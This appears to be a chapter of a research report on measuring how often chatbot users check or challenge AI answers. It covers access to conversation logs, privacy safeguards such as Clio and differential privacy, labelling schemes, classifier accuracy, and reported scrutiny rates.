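Anyone can read the conversations in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, relabel them and dispute the result, which company logs don't allow. But the people in them are unusual. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the first two datasets, they found many requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and many attempts to test what the models could do or would refuse in LMSYS-Chat-1M. People testing a model will probably challenge it more than people working to a deadline. ShareChat has a different bias, since people presumably share the conversations they find impressive, funny or outrageous.

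Researchers can also recruit a panel of people who agree to donate their chat histories. This gives them real conversations along with facts about each donor, such as their job or their answers to a survey on trust. Panels are small and expensive, and donors can leave out anything that embarrasses them. "What else moves the scrutiny rate, and how to separate it out" discusses a panel at Rutgers University.

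| Route | Who can read the conversations | What outsiders receive | Can outsiders repeat the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio (Anthropic Insights) | A few authorised staff, for limited purposes such as enforcing the rules of use | Descriptions of groups, and counts | Only with Anthropic's help |
| OpenAI's classifiers | Nobody, for the purposes of the study | Totals covering at least 100 users | No, though they can apply similar labels to public data |
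| Public collections | Anyone, sometimes after accepting a licence | The conversations | Yes |
| Donated panels | The research team | Whatever the donors agreed to | Sometimes |

Anthropic has tried to give outside researchers some access to its own method. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the studies and gave the teams the totals and descriptions, after removing or redacting fewer than 5 per cent of the groups in each study. The teams were free to publish results that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic made the aggregate data public.

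This lets outsiders influence the questions, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the answers. The three teams tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which is less casual. An outside team measuring user scrutiny would face the same problem and would have to trust Anthropic's staff to notice it.

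### Whether the summaries leak

Clio relies on a series of imperfect safeguards to protect privacy, on the assumption that they are unlikely to fail together. Annamalai and colleagues tested this assumption on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They added invented medical conversations to a sample of WildChat, then simulated an outsider who knows a little about one person, can add conversations to the pool and reads the published descriptions. When Claude models ran the pipeline, an outsider who knew the person's age, gender and one symptom could name their medical condition in 39 per cent of cases. A model guessing from the same facts without Clio's output was right in 22 per cent. With other companies' models, the outsider succeeded in 42 to 81 per cent of cases.

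Those tests used about 1,000 conversations, far fewer than a real study would. With 100,000 conversations and an outsider who knew five symptoms, the version with Claude models revealed the condition in only 2 per cent of cases. But in those cases the outsider could be certain of the answer, and a privacy promise is meant to cover everyone.

The grading model's failure is more worrying. It flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues confidently extracted a condition, and gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy. Its stated reason was that an age, a gender and a common illness identify nobody, which is true of each one separately. The 98 per cent accuracy from 2024 was measured on descriptions with details such as names and addresses written into them, so it is weak evidence about detecting leaks of this kind.

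Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth attempting. It announces the dates of a sample only after the study, and planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and then pass a human review. It also gave the data from its 2026 pilot to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The closest they came was linking one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to try. The attack looks impractical against a large study for now, but that could change as Anthropic gives more people access.

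Summaries that quote users are much riskier. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested summaries of 3,000 artificial conversations, many of which contained made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable phrases. When the summaries quoted examples, this planted text appeared in those for 50 of the 52 conversation groups that contained any. Publishing summaries only for groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting text that looked like an identifier reduced this to zero, but excluded 41 per cent of the groups. The deletion rules included patterns that matched the planted text, so the result is weaker evidence that they would protect real users, who identify themselves in ways that nobody has written a rule for.

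A scrutiny rate avoids most of these dangers because counts of "yes" and "no" answers contain no text to leak, but it can still expose people in small groups. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent of users showed low frustration and 29 per cent medium, so the missing category must contain one conversation. With a yes/no question, hiding the smaller number doesn't help unless the larger number is hidden too.

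### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model following instructions. The idea is to add random noise to a result, so that nobody can tell from it whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results E,

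Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure that we can set to zero. With ε = 1, including someone's record can make any given result at most 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 0.04, at most 4 per cent more likely. With ε = 25, the limit is a factor of about 72 billion, which is too weak to guarantee meaningful privacy.

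Suppose we want to publish the number of conversations in which the user checked or challenged an answer, while protecting people as well as single conversations. We include at most 10 conversations per user, so removing one person changes the count by at most 10. The usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution. The scale of the noise is the largest change one person can make, divided by ε. With ε = 1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is 10√2, or about 14 conversations.

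Privacy noise of 14 conversations amounts to 0.14 percentage points in a sample of 10,000. If the true share is 17 per cent, random sampling adds an error of about 0.38 points, so the privacy noise hardly matters. In a subgroup of 100 conversations, the same noise amounts to 14 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of about 4. The published figure would be below 3 per cent or above 31 per cent about one time in four. The two errors are equal at about 1,400 conversations, and privacy noise is the main source of uncertainty in smaller samples.

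The added noise distorts rates most for small subgroups, which are often the interesting ones. We would like separate rates for deadlines and definitions, and perhaps for lawyers and teenagers. Repeated measurement also requires more noise. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values of successive releases add up, so a company that published the rate every week for a year and wanted to keep the total at 1 would have to add 52 times as much noise to each figure. Even with 10,000 conversations a week, that noise would have a standard deviation of more than 7 percentage points. Better accounting methods reduce the extra noise but don't eliminate it.

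Privacy protection degrades written summaries more than counts. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania, a differentially private system related to Clio. It adds noise when it chooses the centres of its groups, measures their size, and counts how often keywords from a fixed list apply to the conversations in each group. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords with the highest noisy counts, without seeing any conversations.

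To measure how much quality is lost by protecting privacy, Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The overlap score was 0.723 at their weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at their strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the noisy grouping step caused much of the loss in quality. A model asked to choose between the two kinds of summary chose the private ones 62 to 70 per cent of the time, but it rated both poorly, with average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

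Urania also resisted attacks by Annamalai and colleagues better than Clio did, though only at settings too loose for practical use. With ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the outsider's confident guesses about Urania were right, depending on the model, while all of those about Clio were right. With ε = 50, the figure for Urania rose to between 58 and 100 per cent. Because the protection depends on ε, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε tells users very little about how well they are protected.

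Google has since applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, its assistant (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). A model answered 21 yes/no questions about each conversation, and the researchers published the percentages with a total ε of at most 0.04. Some of the questions were about how users react to the results, such as whether they ask for a small change or start again with nearly the same request. The same method could be used for a question about whether users check what the AI tells them. Such a strict ε was practical partly because the sample was large and random, so any given conversation was probably not in it.

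However, this guarantee, like the one in Liu and colleagues' original version, protects only a single conversation. Somebody who had 50 conversations about the same illness would have weaker protection than the stated figure. Protecting the whole person requires accounting for every conversation they contribute. In our example, a limit of 10 conversations per person made the noise ten times larger. Liu and colleagues list protecting the whole person as an open problem for their system.

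### Following one person over time

The most useful data for measuring calibrated trust would cover the same people over time. Suppose our applicant catches the assistant giving a wrong deadline. If their trust is well calibrated, they should check deadlines more often the next month and keep accepting definitions. To see whether they do, we have to know that both months' logs come from the same person. If the scrutiny rate falls from 17 to 11 per cent between separate samples, we can't tell whether each user is checking less or the most sceptical users have left.

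Anthropic's protections depend partly on not linking a user's conversations over time. Each study draws its own random sample from its own period, so Anthropic believes that combining studies would not help anyone identify a user. It says it would reconsider if it supported research that follows people over time. Its standard for released data, taken from draft European guidelines, is that no combination of attributes should be unique to one person. A year of one person's questions would almost certainly fail to meet that standard, even with the name removed.

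Differential privacy permits more than the rules do. Suppose the company calculates, for each of 10,000 users, how much the share of answers they question changed after they caught an error, and publishes only the average. Each person then contributes one number between −1 and 1, however many conversations they had. With ε = 1, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.014 percentage points, so the published figure would be accurate and safe. But someone would first have to assemble the linked histories of 10,000 people, and Liu and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not cover the risks of collecting data in one place. Noise added to the average would not protect the histories themselves from a thief, a court order or a curious employee.

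Whether a company may build such histories depends largely on what its users have agreed to. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations, so the company doesn't ask users about each study. Anthropic left business customers out of both the 2024 results and the 2026 pilot. The pilot's study of its coding tool included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI likewise excluded people who had opted out of letting it train on their messages.

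Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that employees get no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. It also states that a separate version for safety work can trace results back to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff can see those results. Both statements matter to someone deciding what to type, but few people are likely to read the page first.

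Companies can also change what they tell users. In June 2025, Anthropic's web page introducing Clio still said that the company did not train its models on users' conversations by default. By August 2026, Anthropic had removed that line. Training a model and counting checks are different uses of a conversation, but a user who relied on the old wording might not make that distinction.

Asking people directly would remove much of the difficulty. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of how they use Claude, and may analyse their answers together if they take part in several studies. If those summaries follow each person closely enough, researchers could compare someone's stated trust with their behaviour, which is close to what a study of calibration needs. However, people who volunteer for interviews about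 AI are less typical users. They have probably thought about AI more than most, and may check its answers more carefully once they know their checking is being measured.

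## How a user's reply is labelled as accepting, checking or challenging

Researchers with access to conversations still need a rule for deciding which replies count as scrutiny, and a program that can apply it to thousands of replies. Published studies use quite different rules, and their programs mislabel many replies, so two teams could report very different rates of scrutiny from the same log.

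### Five replies under three schemes

Biswas and Lin label each reply as accepting, checking, challenging or "not qualifying". The last label is for ineligible replies, including those too ambiguous to interpret, such as a bare "ok".

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for any explicit sign that a user was pleased or displeased, because they wanted examples of good and bad answers for training models. Their scheme has one type of positive feedback, such as thanks or praise, and four types of negative feedback: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and says how to fix it, points out an error without saying how to fix it, or asks for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same types to label every user message after the first.

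Anthropic's AI Fluency Index labels whole conversations rather than single replies. A model answers 11 yes/no questions about each conversation. Three concern discernment: whether the user checked facts, questioned the AI's reasoning or noticed missing context. The others cover habits such as clarifying a goal or specifying a format.

Suppose the assistant has written our applicant a few paragraphs about the housing grant, including the 14 March deadline. The table shows how each scheme would probably classify five possible replies, based on its published definitions.

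| Reply | Four labels | Feedback types | Fluency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, thanks. Help me with the cover letter." | Accepting | Positive | No discernment |
| "Are you sure?" | Checking | Negative: asks for clarification | Checks facts |
| "Their website has the 7th." | Challenging | Negative: points out an error and corrects it | Checks facts |
| "I meant the grant for renters. When does that close?" | Unclear | Negative: rephrases | Clarifies the goal |
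| "Make it shorter." | Accepting | Negative, but the type is unclear | Refines the work |

Under the feedback scheme, 80 per cent of these replies are negative. The scrutiny rate is 40 per cent if we count the rephrased question as accepting, 50 per cent if we exclude it and 60 per cent if we count it as challenging. Under the Fluency Index, 40 per cent of conversations contain fact-checking if the replies come from five separate conversations, and 100 per cent if they all come from one.

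The rephrased question is hard to label because the user rejects the answer without disputing the date. The assistant may have given the correct date for the wrong grant. Biswas and Lin's boundary rules don't determine which label applies, but Liu and colleagues give their classifier a very similar example of rephrasing, in which a user explains that by "house" they meant an apartment.

Labelling schemes differ most on how to treat "Make it shorter". It counts as negative feedback when the aim is to find unsatisfactory answers, but as a good habit when the aim is to find skilled users, because Anthropic regards refining a draft as a sign of fluency with AI. A measure of trust should count it as neither, since people can want a shorter text while believing all of it. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safety Nudges*, a study of replies to doubtful answers. They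 count source requests, fact-checks and challenges as "direct scrutiny", and treat a request to change the format as continuing with the task.

A request for a shorter text can come from a dissatisfied user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which people had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. One person asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, disliked the result and replied only "SHORTER". Under the feedback scheme, this reply would have counted as dissatisfaction, but nothing suggests that the person doubted any facts.

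All three schemes capture "Are you sure?", but the feedback scheme labels it "asks for clarification", the same label it gives to requests for details the answer left out. Readers can't calculate a checking rate from a published total for that label, because the total includes users who didn't doubt the answer and only wanted more detail.

Studies of coding agents, which write and run code for a user, use different categories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies developers' messages as corrections, rejections, failure reports or "non-pushback". It counts "why did you use a list here?" as non-pushback, although asking for the grounds of a claim is checking under Biswas and Lin's rules. It also counts users changing their own minds ("on second thought, skip the tests") as pushback. A pushback rate therefore can't be compared with a scrutiny rate, even for the same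 session.

When a reply fits more than one label, Liu and colleagues choose correction over question, as Biswas and Lin do, and choose rephrasing only if no other label fits. Such rules matter little in practice, since only about 1 per cent of the messages Liu and colleagues labelled needed one.

None of these schemes has a label for a user who overlooks an error, which is a more serious gap. This case matters most for overreliance, and in a log it looks exactly like accepting a correct answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues adapted an older scheme that did have such a label, "Ignore and Continue", but they dropped it because they didn't know which answers were wrong.

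### What to divide by

Even with perfect labels, the rate of checking or challenging depends on the denominator. For example, a log might contain five users, ten conversations and 40 replies. Thirty of the replies are eligible because they engage with a checkable claim, and six of those check or challenge it. The six come from two users across three conversations. The rate is then 15 per cent of all replies, 20 per cent of eligible replies, 30 per cent of conversations or 40 per cent of users.

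Each version of the measure can change for reasons unrelated to doubt. The share of all replies that question the assistant falls if more people start using it to write poems. The share of conversations containing such a reply rises if conversations get longer, and the share of users who send one rises the longer we watch them, since almost everyone will question something within a year.

Eligible replies are the best denominator for studying trust, because the hit rate (h) and the false-alarm rate (f) only make sense for answers that can be right or wrong. With this denominator, though, a user who sends 1,000 replies has as much influence on the rate as 1,000 users who send one each. Averaging each user's own rate would avoid this, but it requires linking a person's conversations over time, which raises privacy problems.

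One can't convert a rate per reply directly into a rate per conversation, because users don't scrutinise each answer independently. In Biswas and Lin's data, about a fifth of the variation in scrutiny lies between conversations, so checks and challenges cluster in some of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small sample of 223 conversations, 77 of which contained all 101 pieces of feedback they counted.

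Researchers also exclude some material before counting. For its index, Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, and used a screening model to remove greetings, test messages and small talk. When it reviewed 200 of the removed chats, none showed any of the 11 behaviours. The published percentages therefore describe only substantive conversations with Claude, and would all be lower if the removed chats were included.

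A model also classifies replies as eligible or ineligible, and it can make mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 eligible replies are checks or challenges. If the model wrongly excludes 200 short acceptances such as "ok, got it", the measured share of checks and challenges rises from 20 to 25 per cent, even though every check and challenge is labelled correctly.

### How accurate the labels are

Two figures describe how well a classifier finds something such as scrutiny. Precision is the share of its positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Both depend on human judgements of what is right, so it matters whether people agree with each other. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

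κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two labellers agree, and p_e is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they do now. Kappa is 1 when the labellers always agree and 0 when p_o equals p_e.

When two of the researchers in Liu and colleagues' study labelled the same conversations, their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for its exact type. People can evidently apply the scheme, though with a fair amount of disagreement. GPT-4o-mini, the model the researchers tested, did much worse. On conversations in which people had labelled every message, its precision was 61.1 per cent and its recall was 35.9 per cent, so it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

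The same model and prompt scored far higher on an easier test, with 100 per cent precision and 69.2 per cent recall. That test used short excerpts whose last message always contained feedback, so few false positives were possible. Most messages in a real log contain no feedback, so an audit has to include such messages.

GPT-4o-mini is a 2024 model, and newer models seem to do better, although the tests are not directly comparable. For Elangovan and colleagues, two researchers labelled 50 replies and agreed on 45. The labels from OpenAI's later gpt-5-mini matched theirs on 86.7 per cent of those 45 when the question was whether a reply was direct scrutiny. Most replies were not scrutiny, so chance alone would have produced agreement about 70 per cent of the time, judging by the kappa of 0.55. On the finer labels, agreement was 60 per cent, with a kappa of 0.38. These were also the easier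 cases, because the researchers had left out the five replies on which they disagreed.

Baumann and colleagues reported better agreement between human labellers, with a kappa of 0.83 on their four labels and 0.89 on whether a message was pushback at all. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, matched the agreed human labels 74 per cent of the time on the four labels and 83 per cent on the pushback question. To label the full dataset they used a small, cheap model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 67 and 79 per cent. Cost matters because the model has to read the whole session up to each message it labels. A published rate may therefore come from a weaker classifier than a lab could build.

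None of these audits used the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well do better. But some of the error comes from the difficulty of the task. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested whether models could spot messages that implicitly conflicted with the user's earlier requests. The models missed many of these messages and tended to label them as normal dialogue. If they treat subtly expressed doubt the same way, most of the checking and challenging they miss will be labelled as accepting.

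Better models also can't detect what users don't express. Saito and colleagues tested whether models could tell from a user's next message that the previous answer had dissatisfied them, and compared the predictions with users' own reports. About 17.8 per cent of messages followed a dissatisfying answer, so random guessing gives an average precision of 17.8 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 per cent, and a small model trained for the task reached 33 per cent. When GPT-5.1 also had the assistant's answer as input, its score fell to about 20 per cent, apparently because it classified ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction. The dataset has only 824 messages and concerns dissatisfaction, not doubt, but it suggests that even a perfect record of what users type would be a poor guide to what they think.

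Labels for whole conversations can be even less reliable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether the user's task was completed in each of 300 conversations. They agreed on 62 per cent, with a kappa of 0.25. Many disagreements involved conversations with no real task, such as those where the user said "Hi" and then left. This is another reason to include "no checkable claim" as an answer when asking whether a user checked the AI's reply.

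Anthropic reports no precision or recall for its 11 questions. It found that most results varied by only 1 to 5 percentage points from day to day, and by 3 points or fewer across six languages. That is reassuring about the sample, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a classifier that missed half of all fact-checks every day would also produce a steady rate.

Biswas and Lin audited their labels, which came from a model called Qwen3-30B-A3B. One person, who could not see the model's labels, reviewed 650 replies. The model's precision was 0.89 for checking, 0.92 for challenging and 0.81 for accepting. With only one reviewer, we can't tell whether other people would have labelled the replies the same way. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure recall, so we don't know what share of each type of reply the model missed.

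### From the observed rate to the true rate

Suppose a classifier labels 200 of 1,000 eligible replies as scrutiny. If its precision is 0.9, then 180 of those labels are right. If its recall is 0.6, those 180 are only 60 per cent of the real cases, so there must be 300. The true scrutiny rate is 30 per cent, not 20. In general:

true rate = observed rate × precision ÷ recall

False positives raise the observed rate and missed cases lower it, so a poor classifier can produce a nearly correct total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' program found 134 pieces of feedback where a person had found 101. Only 58 of the 134 were right (a precision of 0.43), and the program missed more than 40 per cent of the real cases (a recall of about 0.57). Its total was a third too high because false positives outnumbered missed cases.

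The audit of Biswas and Lin's labels gives only a rough lower limit on recall. Of every 1,000 replies labelled, about 216 were labelled as scrutiny, 537 as accepting and 247 as non-qualifying, which makes a scrutiny rate of 29 per cent. Judging by the audit, about 194 of the scrutiny labels were right, while 102 of the accepting labels and 20 of the non-qualifying ones were wrong. If all 122 of those wrongly labelled replies were checks or challenges, the model found only 194 of 316, a recall of 61 per cent, and the true scrutiny rate was about 41 per cent. If none of them were, recall was 100 per cent. Recall could be estimated within this range if Biswas and Lin published the correct label for each mistake.

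Biswas and Lin propose a proper test of the model's labels for future work. At least two people would label a sample that includes replies from every category, without seeing the model's labels, and then settle their disagreements. Such samples usually contain a larger share of the rare categories than the log does, so researchers have to reweight the results. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew equal numbers of conversations from three categories, and its two human labellers agreed with the model 52 and 39 per cent of the time. Reweighting to match the full dataset raised the estimated agreement to 72 and 81 per cent.

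The audit also needs enough real cases of scrutiny. If we estimate a recall of 0.6 from 50 such cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate in the example above could be anywhere from about 24 to 39 per cent, even if we knew the precision exactly. When only one reply in 20 is a check or a challenge, finding 50 cases in a random sample means labelling about 1,000 replies.

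The correction works only if precision and recall are calculated from the same replies as the observed rate, and published figures don't always meet this condition. Liu and colleagues tested their own prompt and an older one from Don-Yehiya and colleagues on the same conversations. The two corrected rates should match, but they are 67 per cent of messages for the newer prompt and 84 per cent for the older one. Precision and recall are presumably based on different counts of messages, so they are only a rough guide to either prompt's accuracy.

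### How a change in recall creates a false trend

If recall stayed the same, a company could still tell whether scrutiny was rising or falling without knowing the true rate. But recall changes whenever someone replaces the classifier. Suppose the true scrutiny rate stays at 30 per cent and precision at 0.9, while a new version of the classifier raises recall from 0.6 to 0.75. The observed rate rises by a quarter, from 20 to 25 per cent, so users appear more vigilant even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

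Changing the prompt used to label replies can change the amount of feedback counted, just as changing the model can. In Liu and colleagues' test, the older prompt yielded 1.1 pieces of feedback per conversation and the newer one 2.11. Recall rose from 27.0 to 35.9 per cent, while precision fell from 76.0 to 61.1 per cent. A researcher who switched from the older prompt to the newer one halfway through a year would see feedback almost double, even if users' behaviour had not changed.

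Even with a fixed classifier, the measured rate of checking can change because recall also depends on how people write. As users get used to an assistant, they may replace "Are you sure about that date?" with "14th??". If the classifier finds 60 per cent of the full questions but only 40 per cent of the short ones, the observed rate could drop from 20 to about 13 per cent with no change in how often people check. A new version of the assistant could also change users' wording, which could distort its developer's comparison of rates before and after the release.

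Precision can change too, even if neither the classifier nor the wording does. When real scrutiny becomes rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the positive labels. In our example, the classifier wrongly flags 20 of the 700 replies that are not scrutiny, or about 2.9 per cent. If the true rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the observed rate falls to about 8.6 per cent and precision drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Someone who still used the old precision would estimate a true rate of about 13 per cent. It is safer to use the false-positive rate, q, which doesn't depend on how common scrutiny is:

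true rate = (observed rate − q) ÷ (recall − q)

This gives the right answer of 10 per cent.

To detect false trends, a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and have people label a fresh sample from each period. Comparing the classifiers shows how much of a trend comes from the new classifier rather than from users, and the fresh labels show whether recall has changed because people write differently. However, labelling requires someone to read real conversations, which the privacy protections in tools like Clio are designed to prevent. A company could label public conversations instead, but it would then have to assume that its classifier works equally well on its own users' conversations.

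## How often chatbot users check and challenge answers

Studies report that users question or correct a chatbot in anywhere from less than 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent of their messages. Differences in labels and denominators explain much of this range. The two largest studies report 8.7 per cent and 28.7 per cent, and both figures can be right.

### Fact-checking in conversations with Claude

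Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from 20 to 26 January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7 per cent of the conversations, questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8 per cent, and noticed that Claude might lack some context in 20.3 per cent. Fact-checking was the rarest of the 11 behaviours Anthropic counted. By comparison, users clarified their goal in 51.1 per cent of conversations and refined earlier work in 85.7 per cent.

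One conversation can show several of these behaviours, so we can't add the figures. The share of conversations with at least one of the three lies between 20.3 and 44.8 per cent. Noticing missing context differs from doubting an answer. If our grant applicant writes, "I should have said I'm a student", they are adding information Claude didn't have, and they may believe all its answers so far.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9 per cent of conversations where they also refined their work, compared with 3.2 per cent of other conversations. They noticed missing context in 22.8 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent. Anthropic advises users to "stay in the conversation" partly for this reason, but acknowledges that the link is only a correlation.

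There are two simple explanations for at least part of the gap. The behaviours overlap, because someone who questions an answer and gets a better one has refined their work. Conversations with refinement are also probably longer, which gives users more answers to question. If users in both groups were equally likely to question each answer, the conversations with refinement would need about six times as many answers to produce the whole gap. Anthropic doesn't publish conversation lengths, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to length.

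### When the output looks finished

In 12.3 per cent of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but questioned the results less.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Refines earlier work | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
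| Notices missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, given the 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others. The drop in fact-checking is small in percentage points but amounts to two fifths of the rate in other conversations. Users also questioned artifacts less while refining them more, which is odd because refining and questioning otherwise go together. Based on the overall link between the two, we would expect users to question Claude's reasoning in about 17 per cent of artifact conversations, but they did so in 13 per cent.

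Anthropic offers three possible reasons. People may see a polished product and assume it needs no further checking. They may be doing work where facts matter less, such as designing a screen layout. Or they may check the product outside the conversation, for instance by running the code.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a small study of people with little experience of making charts, fits the idea that polished output discourages checking. Participants made charts with ChatGPT and rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 on average. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, mostly questions about how ChatGPT had transformed or combined the numbers. Several participants trusted ChatGPT because it followed their instructions well, and one praised a chart for being clear and easy to understand, though neither quality shows that the numbers are right.

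Facts mattering less could explain much of the fall, because Anthropic's denominator includes conversations with no facts to check. The study that produced the 28.7 per cent figure also provides some evidence that people check code elsewhere.

### Scrutiny reply by reply

Biswas and Lin labelled 489,283 pairs of answers and replies from 98,007 conversations in ShareChat and WildChat. About three quarters of the replies were eligible, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of these. The rate was 30.3 per cent in ShareChat and 25.2 per cent in WildChat.

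Challenges seem somewhat more common than checks. After users accepted one answer, 10.1 per cent of their next replies were challenges and 8.2 per cent were checks.

How often users scrutinise replies varies widely by task. Biswas and Lin identified the tenth of conversations with the highest scrutiny rates, among those with at least five eligible replies. This group included 14.0 per cent of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4 per cent of those that began with a request for information, and 5.2 per cent of those that began with a writing task.

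The low figure for writing fits Anthropic's finding about artifacts, but the high figure for technical help seems not to, since code is also an artifact. Checking outside the conversation may explain this. A programmer who runs the code and finds a fault often comes back and says, "It still crashes". Biswas and Lin would label this a challenge, but Anthropic's classifiers might not count it as checking a fact or questioning Claude's reasoning. Someone whose draft letter contains a wrong date gets no error message, so they have less reason to come back.

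### Named authorities, links and hedges

In Biswas and Lin's study, a program flagged 31.9 per cent of eligible answers for language that invoked research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A reviewer checked about 20 of the flagged answers and found that only 67 per cent of the flags were right, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1.

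Some of the remaining gap may arise because exported conversations leave out sources that users saw on the screen. Only 0.5 per cent of the recorded answers from Perplexity, which stores its sources in separate fields, contain a web address. Even with those fields included, the records have no source for 39.8 per cent of the Perplexity answers that appear to cite one.

In these records, users were more likely to check or challenge an answer in their replies when it included links, even though they could open the links instead of asking. Biswas and Lin measure this with a relative risk ratio, the factor by which the number of checks or challenges per acceptance changes when an answer includes links. After adjusting for the task, the platform, the length of the answer and other factors, they found ratios of 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging. Perhaps assistants give links mostly when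 the subject is contentious or the user has already asked for evidence. Users may also open the link and find that it doesn't support the answer. The pattern is weaker within ShareChat alone, where it could be due to chance.

A user study suggests that most people don't open such links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) tracked how often participants hovered over or clicked on a chatbot's sources. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. People report being more careful than this. In the survey by Pyae, only 8.5 per cent said that they rarely verify a chatbot's answers. Some of them may check in other ways, such as a web search, and some may overstate how often they check.

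Expressions of uncertainty matter more for the argument about alignment, which assumes that honest signals of doubt lead users to doubt the answers they should. The ratios for answers that expressed uncertainty were 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. If plain answers drew 16 checks and 24 challenges for every 100 acceptances, hedged answers would draw about 17.6 checks and 25 challenges, raising the scrutiny rate from 28.6 to 29.9 per cent.

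An effect this small is discouraging, but it doesn't show that users ignore honest warnings. The program that flagged uncertainty looked for phrases such as "may be" anywhere in an answer, so it counted routine hedges along with specific warnings like "the only notice I found is from last year". About 28 per cent of the flagged answers that a reviewer inspected expressed no uncertainty. Biswas and Lin also didn't know which answers were wrong, so they couldn't test whether the hedges appeared in those answers.

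Users reacted to uncertainty differently when they wanted technical help. They checked uncertain answers slightly more than others (a ratio of 1.08) but challenged them less (0.86). A programmer may see less point in telling an assistant it is wrong when it has already said it might be. Refusals had a much larger effect, with a ratio of 2.93 for challenges when people were seeking information. A cautious assistant could therefore have a high scrutiny rate because its refusals annoy people.

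None of these features predicts users' replies well. Biswas and Lin scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the answer scored 0.551, while those based on the task and the position in the conversation scored 0.592. Adding all the other variables, including the model's name, raised the score only to 0.621. These variables therefore leave out most of what leads a user to question an answer.

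### Whether one doubt leads to another

Scrutiny clusters in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five eligible replies, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers in the tenth with the most scrutiny. This clustering widens the margin of error for any scrutiny rate, because ten replies from one conversation provide less information than ten from separate conversations. If a log has ten eligible replies per conversation and a fifth of the variation lies between conversations, as in Biswas and Lin's data, 1,000 replies give an estimate only about as precise as 350 independent replies would.

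Users who had questioned the previous eligible answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. This may be because catching an error makes people warier, which would be a good sign that their trust responds to evidence. Alternatively, some conversations may contain more questioning throughout because the subject is difficult, the model is weak or the user is sceptical.

Biswas and Lin shuffled the replies within each conversation, which removes the effect of their order but keeps the amount of scrutiny the same. In the real conversations, users checked 13.6 points more often after a check than after an acceptance. After shuffling, the gap was still 10.8 points. For challenges, the gap fell from 24.6 to 18.3 points. The order of the replies therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the repetition in checking and 6 points in challenging.

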